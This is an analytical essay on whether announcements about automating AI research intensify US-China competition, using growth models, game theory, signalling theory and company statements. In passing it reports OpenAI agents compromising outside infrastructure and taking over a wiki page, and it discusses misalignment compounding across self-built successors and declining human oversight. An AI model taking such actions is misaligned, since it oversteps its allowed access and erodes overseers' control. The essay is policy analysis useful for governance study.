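# Does Announcing the Automation of AI Research Intensify the International AI Race?

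## The question and the ideas it depends on

AI research automation means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing better ones. This work includes writing and debugging code, running experiments, preparing training data and deciding which ideas deserve scarce computing time. Leading AI companies already use their own models for much of this work. Several have announced plans to automate more of it, and some, along with US officials, argue that the United States must stay ahead of China.

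An announcement here is a public statement about the automation of AI research that gives a target, a progress figure or a warning. Critics worry that announcements push rivals to race harder, and that a harder race will produce self-improving AI before anyone can make it safe. This worry is plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### Partial automation and full self-improvement

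In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports the findings. It counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation, and it ranks the work from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and then coming up with ideas for new ones, to setting the strategy of a whole research programme at the top. Full automation would require AI to do all of this work. At the time of the workshop, AI contributed most near the bottom. One participant, a successful machine learning researcher, said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

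Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors with little or no human input. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term more broadly, applying it even where humans still do almost all of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for a system that develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that "we are not there yet". According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), leading companies are divided between these two uses. A foreign official could therefore misread a company's truthful report of progress on RSI in Ord's sense as a report of progress on RSI in Anthropic's sense.

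The fact that AI does a growing share of the research is also weak evidence of RSI in the strict sense. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it does not show that the gains from one cycle feed the next, and a better component does not necessarily make the system a better researcher. A company whose models write nearly all of its code may still depend on people to choose the problems, which Anthropic identified as the remaining gap in its own case.

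### Why a small lead could grow

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument leaves out diminishing returns: the easy discoveries come first, and later ones cost more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put them back in. Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. With computing power and human labour held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

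s + r × k > 1

Here s is the percentage change in the pace of discovery when efficiency is already 1% higher. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The number k is the percentage gain in AI capability from 1% more efficiency, and r is the percentage gain in the pace of discovery from 1% more capability, so r × k is the strength of the loop that runs through AI itself. If s were 0.5, r × k would have to add more than 0.5.

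Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that each one-point gain on a standard capability index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They put the actual return since coding agents appeared at around 9%, and rising. They call this calculation rough, and the inputs are poor (for example, no company publishes how much computing power it uses to run AI researchers). *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same balance as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics, and argues that the threshold is a property of the whole research system, not a particular level of machine intelligence.

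A toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates how accelerating progress affects a lead, the gap in capability between the developer in front and the one behind. In the model, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader is 1.25 times as fast as the rival after two years, 1.5 times as fast after three, and three times as fast after three years and nine months, even though the delay between them stays at six months. If speeds simply doubled every two years, the same delay would keep the leader about 1.2 times as fast.

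No real process would follow that curve to its end. Training a new model takes time, and Ord expects ever-faster growth to end once developers cannot shorten the cycle any further. The arithmetic also holds only if the rival learns nothing from the leader, and in practice rivals copy. Still, a developer who believes that leads widen has reason to fear even a short delay. Even if that belief is wrong, it increases race pressure, which is the incentive to move faster or take more risk because a rival may get there first.

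### What the experts agree on, and what they do not

Participants in the CSET workshop agreed that frontier companies already use their own best models to build better ones, often before releasing those models to the public, and that the models do more of the work with each generation. They also agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and deserves preparation now, although they differed widely on how likely it is. One danger they saw was that human oversight of the research would probably decline, because the process would produce fewer outputs that people can follow and leave less time to check them. Another was that companies, governments and the public would have less time to react to each new capability.

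People disagree about where the process leads, and Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to four pictures of how automation works. In the explosive picture, AI gives researchers a boost of perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, then a thousandfold, and overcomes each bottleneck on the way. A second group of participants might accept that the share of automated work will rise but expect the scientific returns to shrink, so that capabilities level off early; the report calls this a "fizzle". Others think in terms of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a system nobody can speed up eventually limit the speed of the whole. If AI writes code and runs experiments but cannot devise research programmes or operate data centres, people remain closely involved and progress stays manageable. In the fourth picture, the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast but keeps requiring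 new kinds of human contribution.

The workshop found that data may not settle which of these views is right, at least in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a limit on general intelligence, while an optimist blames poor software tools that someone will soon fix. When the share of automated tasks rises, the optimist sees momentum, and the sceptic replies that those tasks were easy to specify and grade. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that excels at AI research would be good at much else, such as manufacturing or military strategy, without a large effort to gather data in each field.

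If well-informed people inside the industry cannot tell whether automating AI research will lead to an intelligence explosion or fizzle out, an intelligence analyst in another country is unlikely to do better. The analyst has to guess, and a cautious government may plan for the worst case.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

Arguments about announcements tend to shift between three comparisons. The one that most directly isolates the effect of an announcement is between announcing work and doing the same work silently. If a company reaches the same milestones on the same dates either way, whatever changes abroad when it publishes them is the effect of the announcement. Silence is a realistic alternative because, as Toner and colleagues warn, enormous acceleration could happen secretly inside companies, with few outward signs until the resulting systems begin to act in the world.

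A different comparison is between automating AI research and not automating it. Most of the dangers that critics cite come from the automation itself and would be just as real if a company never announced it. Ord, for example, argues that RSI would speed up capabilities relative to safety research, and that it could let a single misaligned system corrupt all of its successors.

The remaining comparison is between the reasons given for a target. Rivalry framing means justifying a programme by the need to stay ahead of a named competitor. A company could announce the same target for the same year and justify it by the prospect of new medicines. According to a paper published by Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, the narrative of an "AI race" worsens an already severe lack of trust between the United States and China. That claim is about the justification, and it could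 be true even if the target itself alarmed nobody.

Only two of the comparisons are about announcements. One is between announcing and staying silent, and the other is between citing rivalry and citing other reasons. Evidence that automated research is dangerous, or that China is also pursuing it, doesn't settle either comparison.

### From a statement to a loss of safety

An announcement does the harm that critics fear only if a rival draws an inference from it, the rival acts on that inference, and the response reduces safety.

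The statement has to be specific and public enough to reach the rival, and the rival then has to infer something new from it. The rival may already know what the statement reveals (from published research, hiring or satellite images of data centres) or may dismiss it as marketing. The CSET report notes that companies have some incentive to share information selectively to attract investment, and foreign governments presumably know this.

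Next, the rival has to respond by accelerating. It might instead do nothing, because it lacks the chips, or seek talks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the links up to this point, with the usual direction reversed. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited the announcement as a reason why the United States should not halt on its own. A think tank's argument does not show that a government or company changed what it did.

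The last link is the loss of safety. Speed need not reduce safety if the developer also speeds up its safety work. The danger is premature self-improvement, which means automating AI research further or sooner than available safety methods justify. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. However, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A manager who signs off on thousands of changes that nobody has read has approved them in form only. The same degree of automation could therefore be premature in one year and reasonable a few years later, once better methods of checking exist.

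### What would count as intensification

Four kinds of change would count as intensifying the race. Spending on chips, staff and data centres could rise beyond existing plans. Developers could bring forward training runs, releases or target dates. They could cut safety effort by shortening tests or moving researchers to other work. Governments could become less willing to negotiate limits. These changes need not happen together, since a country might spend more while also negotiating, as rivals have sometimes done in arms control.

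Spending and speed are the easiest to observe and the easiest to misread, because they were already rising steeply. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. A rise in the months after an announcement means little unless it is faster than those trends.

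Announcements and acceleration have a common cause. When a new generation of models becomes good enough to do research tasks, developers in both countries gain the same reason to automate at about the same time, and the leading companies also gain something to announce. Announcements and acceleration would then rise together even if nobody abroad paid attention to the announcements. Better evidence that an announcement had an effect would be a rival that changes course soon after it but not after comparable unannounced progress, or internal documents that cite it. Cuts to safety testing and a refusal to negotiate are also stronger evidence than spending, because better models alone do not explain them.

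### Two games with different lessons

People who argue about the AI race often have a particular game in mind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but races if it expects the other to race.

A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, yields both games from the same ingredients. Take some illustrative numbers. The country that develops advanced AI first gains 10 and the other gains 0. If both proceed at the same pace, each has an even chance, and a country that races alone wins nine times in ten. If anyone races, both countries bear an expected cost from catastrophe. Set that cost at 2, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma (each cell gives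 Country 1's payoff, then Country 2's):

| Prisoner's dilemma | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, −1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever Country 2 does, Country 1 gains by racing: 7 beats 5, and 3 beats −1. Now raise the cost of catastrophe to 6 and leave everything else alone:

| Trust dilemma | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
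|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 5, 5 | −5, 3 |
| **Country 1 races** | 3, −5 | −1, −1 |

If its rival shows restraint, a country now does better by showing restraint too (5) than by racing (3). But restraint against a racing rival is the worst outcome, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if a country thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to show restraint too.

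An announcement therefore has different effects in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival was going to race anyway, so the announcement can at most change how fast it races. In the trust dilemma, an announcement that lowers the rival's confidence from 70% to 60% is enough to make it race instead of holding back.

Researchers disagree about which game describes the real situation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue for the trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, a war over it or a loss of control would also threaten the racing state's survival. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and arrives at mutual sabotage. Part of the disagreement is over what restraint means. For Abraham and colleagues, it means a slower and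 more careful pace, so one country still gets there first and the fear of losing still matters. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, uses restraint to mean that nobody builds the system. Building alone is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The harm of losing the race does not affect the threshold.

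In all of these models, the players act on the harms and odds they perceive, and announcements can shift those perceptions in opposite directions. A warning that self-improving AI may escape control makes catastrophe seem more harmful, which makes the situation more like a trust dilemma. A statement that the work is well advanced and that America must win makes a rival less confident that America will hold back. Companies have sometimes made both statements in the same document.

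## What American companies and officials have announced, and the reasons they gave

A company that announces a plan to automate AI research can give one reason for doing the work and another for making the plan public, and people who quote the announcements often confuse the two. Most of the statements about automation don't mention a rival, and most of the statements about China are requests for something other than faster automation, although many people assume that American companies defend automation as the way to beat China. The exceptions are few, but they affect how a rival is likely to interpret the other statements.

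### OpenAI's two dates

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have systems working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was more guarded, calling the intern date "plausible" on the livestream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a post the next day, which *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces, he described both dates as internal goals and added that the company "may totally fail".

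Altman's post set goals of building an AI intern that would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and later a "true automated AI researcher." He said he was publishing the goals because the possible effects were so large that openness was in the public interest. He did not explain why OpenAI wanted an automated researcher, and he mentioned no competitor.

The target also replaced an older, vaguer one, artificial general intelligence (AGI). When asked on the livestream when AGI would arrive, Altman replied that the term had become overloaded. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he said OpenAI would aim for an automated researcher by March 2028 and define that, instead of looking for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. A dated goal is easier to check than the arrival of AGI if someone says what would count as reaching it, but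 Altman's post did not say.

### Anthropic's figures of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which combined a progress report with a warning. According to its most quoted figures, Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

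In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff to estimate their output with Mythos Preview, its strongest Claude model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because software developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, used the code figure to estimate the effect of coding agents. He calculated that they alone would have more than doubled what a researcher gets done if each line were as good and as concise as before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about each line. Anthropic thinks Claude's code is now roughly as good as its engineers' code, but it did not report whether Claude takes more lines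 to do the same job.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes how Anthropic converts staff productivity into faster progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. The Redwood analysis estimates that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough. If employees really were four times as productive, the pace would therefore nearly double by Redwood's estimate but fall far short of doubling by Anthropic's.

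Anthropic's evidence on research itself was more limited. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

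A second test measured judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The company's best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because this sample included only moments when the researchers had chosen badly, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when they had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

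Anthropic said it published because RSI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It warned that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend, could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Some readers suspected other motives as well. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who saw in the post "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". It also cites the analyst Michael Spencer, who noticed that the latest large seed investments were going to start-ups working on self-improvement. Sincere concern and marketing can both be real motives, and investors are an audience for these figures whether or not Anthropic wrote with them in mind.

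### September 2026: the intern and the 26%

OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached its first goal on time. It now defined a research intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI judged its success by its own measurements and did not report how many GPUs the intern runs on, although Altman's original goal had specified the scale. It also reported "strong progress" towards the automated researcher planned for March 2028.

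OpenAI's headline figure for mid-August was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company added up the time that AI agents spent running across its research organisation, divided it by an eight-hour day, and compared the total with the working days of its staff. A researcher who keeps four agents busy for eight hours adds four agent-workdays, whether or not the results are useful. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

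OpenAI listed several limits. Overall progress probably lags behind these measures because of bottlenecks like those Amdahl's law describes. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. Agents did very little high-level planning. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. A system that needs this much steering can still meet a definition that includes human direction, but it is far from able to do research alone.

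This time OpenAI also gave reasons for the work, saying that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper for people everywhere, help solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), and produce defences against dangerous AI agents. It said it was publishing because the public needs to know how AI is developing in order to have a say in it. But it wrote that the benefits of automated research do not mean it should pursue rapid RSI, and that "we do not yet know how" to reach full RSI safely.

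That admission followed a summer in which OpenAI paused some training after its agents compromised outside infrastructure. Days before the post, Fortune (2026) reported new evidence that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, which the company had not disclosed. The warning may have been sincere, but these incidents would also have made it hard to publish a report of pure success.

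Later in September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* used a different measure, grading the company's own research and development work by how much of it Claude does. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

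The 26% is a share of tasks, so it does not measure how much those tasks contributed to the company's progress. An AI model did the grading, and Park notes that a third party or another company's model would have to check the grader to confirm the figure. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. In one week of July, safety research received 6% of the computing power that went to AI research and development.

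Anthropic said it wanted to show the public, outside experts and governments what happens inside AI companies. It also chose the timing deliberately, because on 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to improve AI more slowly, and agreeing on a slower pace requires measuring the current one first.

On 5 November, the nonprofit METR published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the researchers estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI's own help explained much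 of the change. This is the most useful of these figures because it measures how fast the models improve, while the others count code, running time or tasks.

Anthropic disclosed that it was accelerating, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore cannot retrace how METR reached its conclusion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

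The most recent warning came on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He was responding to Pachocki's proposal for shared limits on how capable new models may become.

### Staying ahead of China

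Anthropic's case about China began earlier and developed separately. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, Amodei published an essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. He argued that if both the United States and China had such AI, China might pull ahead because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. If export controls kept advanced chips out of China, the United States and its allies might be the only ones to have it. He added that even a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can eventually help to build smarter ones.

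Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, expands that essay into two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its controls and leads by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the other, it does not, and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic warns that an authoritarian government with the best AI could automate surveillance and repression and gain a military advantage over democracies.

The paper discusses automation as part of an argument about chips. It argues that more computing power lets a company run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. As AI models take over more of the research, they too run on those chips, and the cycle speeds up. An advantage in computing power then becomes an advantage in algorithms, and eventually "a durable lead in AI itself". Anthropic cites an analysis which found that the Chinese company Huawei would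 produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker NVIDIA in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

Anthropic said the government should stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, and deter distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It did not ask anyone to automate AI research faster. It objected to calling the competition a "race", arguing that there is no finish line, although the same paper describes it as "in large part a race for compute". It conceded that close competition could push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and proposed a large American lead as the remedy.

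In his ChinAI newsletter, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded, including the short deadline. Ding points out that Amodei's date had moved from 2026 to 2028 and jokes that AGI has been two years away for as long as he has worked in the field. This objection is weaker than it might have been a few years ago, because Anthropic wrote that it expected transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with an arrival in 2027, and METR has since found that development at the company is speeding up.

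Ding's objection about adoption is stronger. Anthropic claimed that a government could put new military AI capabilities into use within weeks. Ding found that militaries took much longer to adopt earlier general-purpose technologies. Electricity, for example, transformed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a 12-month lead matters much less, and the drawbacks of export controls, such as pushing China to build its own chip industry, matter more.

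He concedes that self-improving AI might break this pattern, but points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. The experiment reasonably suggests that a whole economy or army could take a long time to reorganise. It is less relevant to Anthropic's narrower claim that automation would widen a lead between AI companies. Those companies have already reorganised their work around AI agents, so the lead could grow long before it affected the wider economy.

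Ding questions whether a larger American lead makes anyone safer. He cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors raises the danger at low levels of capability but can lower it at higher ones. Tighter chip controls would also make it harder to cooperate with China, especially if the two countries later wanted to use the chips to verify an agreement. In its paper, Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts and says they would go best with a large American lead, but it does not account for the effect of chip controls on cooperation.

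### The government's version

Officials use blunter language. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The plan opens by describing the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI, which it compares to the space race. It mainly proposes loosening regulation, building data centres and power supplies quickly, and exporting American AI to allies. It sets no goal for automating AI research. Ding notes that Anthropic's call to promote exports of American AI repeats part of this plan.

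President Trump came closer to linking automation to international rivalry in a November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission. The order instructs the Department of Energy to train AI models on federal scientific data and to build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It cites a race for technological dominance as the reason and compares the urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the research it aims to automate is in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. Better semiconductors would eventually speed up AI development, but automating that development is not among the order's stated goals.

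Government actions can also affect how a company's announcement is read abroad. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. There were also reports that month that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Foreign readers therefore saw Anthropic's warning about self-improvement alongside news that tied the company to American security agencies.

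### Where automation and rivalry meet

The table classifies the main statements and shows where each one connects AI research automation with competition between countries.

| Statement | Kind | Connection between automation and rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, January 2025 | Rivalry claim | AI that helps to build AI could make a temporary lead last |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Rivalry claim | None direct |
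| Altman's post, October 2025 | Target | None |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Programme and rivalry claim | Automates science, not AI research, to win a technology race |
| Anthropic, *2028*, May 2026 | Rivalry claim | Automation turns an advantage in chips into a durable lead |
| Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*, June 2026 | Progress report and warning | Slowing down alone could let less cautious developers catch up |
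| OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, September 2026 | Progress report, target and warning | None |
| Anthropic, *Measurements*, September 2026 | Progress report | Helps companies in democracies build better models faster |

In these statements, no company argues that the United States must automate AI research to beat China. Anthropic comes closest, in the last row. According to Park, it presents AI-led development as a way for companies in democracies to build better models faster and still spend more time on safety tests before release. That makes a lead for democracies one benefit of automation, which is a weaker claim than saying automation is necessary. Amodei's essay and the *2028* paper instead treat automation as coming anyway, and use it to explain why the government should protect the American advantage in chips.

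*When AI builds itself* cites rivalry as a reason not to stop alone. In it, Anthropic wrote that a slowdown would probably be good if it could work, but might leave everyone less safe if it merely let "the least cautious actors" catch up. The company offered to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which fits a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument about durable leads conflicts with that offer, because if automation makes a lead permanent, winning is worth more, coming second is worse, and each side has less reason to trust the other to hold back. Anthropic published that argument on 14 May 2026. Three weeks later it announced that its own AI was writing more than 80% of its code. Anthropic did not say in either document that it is automating its research to beat China, but an official in Beijing who read both could easily reach that conclusion.

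## What a rival can learn from an announcement

An official in Beijing may read that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code. That figure is evidence of automation only if a company that had automated little would have been less likely to publish it. If every AI company would claim rapid progress whether or not it had made any, the claim should not change the official's opinion.

### How far a statement should move opinion

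Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 20% chance that an American company is close to a decisive lead through automation. The company then announces rapid progress. The government believes that a company close to such a lead would make the statement with probability 0.9, and that a company nowhere near one would make it with probability 0.6. Its new estimate is

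(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

Now suppose the government instead gets evidence that is hard to fake, such as a report from someone it trusts who has inspected the company's records. It would expect to see that evidence with probability 0.9 if the lead were near and 0.2 if it were not, so its estimate rises to 0.18 / 0.34, or about 53%. A company with a real lead is equally likely to produce either kind of evidence, so the estimates differ only because a bluffer would find this kind harder to produce.

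A rise of seven points may still matter, because a government close to its threshold for racing could react to a weak signal. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a fall in confidence from 70% to 60% was enough to make a country race. Three such statements from independent sources would also have a larger combined effect, raising the estimate from 20% to 46%. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same investors and read each other's posts, so a government that treated their statements as independent would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

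A rival government can also learn from a company's silence. With the numbers used for the weaker statement, silence would lower the government's estimate from 20% to about 6%, because the government expected a company with a real lead to talk about it. A government that expected such a company to go quiet would raise its estimate instead. So a company that stopped publishing would not necessarily reassure anyone, especially if it had been publishing figures every few months.

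### What it costs to be wrong

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it as easily when it is false as when it is true. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) is a standard reference. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's exaggerated missile claims of the late 1950s were cheap talk as long as nobody could count the missiles. Cheap talk can still inform a listener who knows that the speaker has no reason to lie. It can also carry some information when the speaker has a reputation to protect, as *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) shows for firms that announce products before they are ready.

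A costly signal is one that a bluffer is less willing to send than someone who means it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a national leader can send one. Leaders tie their hands by making a commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for abandoning. They sink costs by paying up front for something they can't recover the money from, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon leaves open why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model fails in some real cases.

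Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two types differ in two ways: when the sender incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Separating these differences yields two more types. The sender incurs installment costs later, whatever it does next. It incurs reducible costs now, but partly recovers them by following through. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Building bomb shelters is a reducible cost of threatening war, because the shelters would limit the damage if war came.

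| Type of cost | When the sender pays | What following through changes | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Sender avoids the cost | A dated target |
| Sunk | Now | Nothing | Money already spent on constructing a data centre |
| Installment | Later | Nothing | Long contracts for electricity |
| Reducible | Now | Sender recovers some of the cost | Chips that automated research will need |

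A dated target commits a company because investors, staff and partners can punish it for missing the date. *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan) cites a study of 101 firms that missed deadlines for new products. Announcing the delay cost them 5.25% of their market value on average. Specific announcements are more credible to investors because they are costly to go back on, according to *Scholarly Insights* (2017), a digest from the American Marketing Association.

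OpenAI's target for a research intern specified little except the date, and OpenAI decided whether it had met the target. A company with much weaker technology could have set the same target at little risk. The 2028 target would be a stronger commitment if OpenAI published a test now and let someone else grade it.

A usage figure such as Anthropic's 80% gives a rival little evidence when it first appears, because outsiders cannot see the codebase. Faking such a figure becomes riskier as the chance of exposure rises. METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data raised that chance, and a company preparing to sell shares also faces legal trouble if it misleads investors. However, a company can exaggerate without publishing anything false by counting lines of code instead of useful results, or hours of agent time instead of discoveries. A rival therefore has to consider which measures the company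 tried and left out.

A company that invests in a data centre has paid for the building, will keep paying for power and staff, and will earn back what it spent on chips if automation works. These costs make the investment much harder to fake than a post on a website. But the company can also earn the money back by selling ordinary AI services, so a developer with no plan to automate research might build the same data centre. The investment is therefore strong evidence that the company expects AI to be profitable, but weak evidence about automated research.

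Quek tested how ordinary people respond to the four types of cost. In 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults to imagine that one country threatens another with war over territory. He told them that the signal had cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and asked them to rate how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a small cost did not make the threat more credible, but a large one made it much more credible. Reducible costs were the only type that made the threat more credible even when they were small.

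Those participants were judging threats in an invented dispute, which is quite different from an intelligence analyst judging a company. Still, if officials respond similarly, the modest embarrassment that OpenAI risked by announcing its target would have added little to its credibility. An earlier experiment by Quek gives another reason for caution. Players in a game paid sunk costs more often when they really were resolved, so the signal was informative, but their opponents were no more likely to give way after seeing it.

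### Several audiences for the same words

AI companies write announcements mainly to impress investors, attract recruits and satisfy regulators, but foreign governments read them too. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest with the first.

A company that wants to attract investment and avoid regulation has a reason not to exaggerate its automation figure, because a high figure pleases investors but may alarm regulators. A foreign reader can then give the figure more credit. That reason disappears if both audiences reward the same exaggeration. Anthropic wanted governments to take self-improvement seriously and agree on a slower pace, and it was also raising money, so a dramatic figure could have helped it with both governments and investors. Its less flattering results deserve more trust for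 the same reason, since a company hoping only to impress would be unlikely to volunteer that its models won just 20% of the time when its researchers had chosen well.

Readers who expect different amounts of bluffing can also correctly reach different conclusions from the same announcement. Suppose two readers initially see a 20% chance that a company has a real lead, and agree that a company with one would announce it with probability 0.9. An investor who has heard many inflated pitches thinks a company without a lead would make the same announcement with probability 0.8, so the investor's estimate rises only to 22%. An engineer with friends at the company puts that probability at 0.3, so the engineer's estimate rises to 43%.

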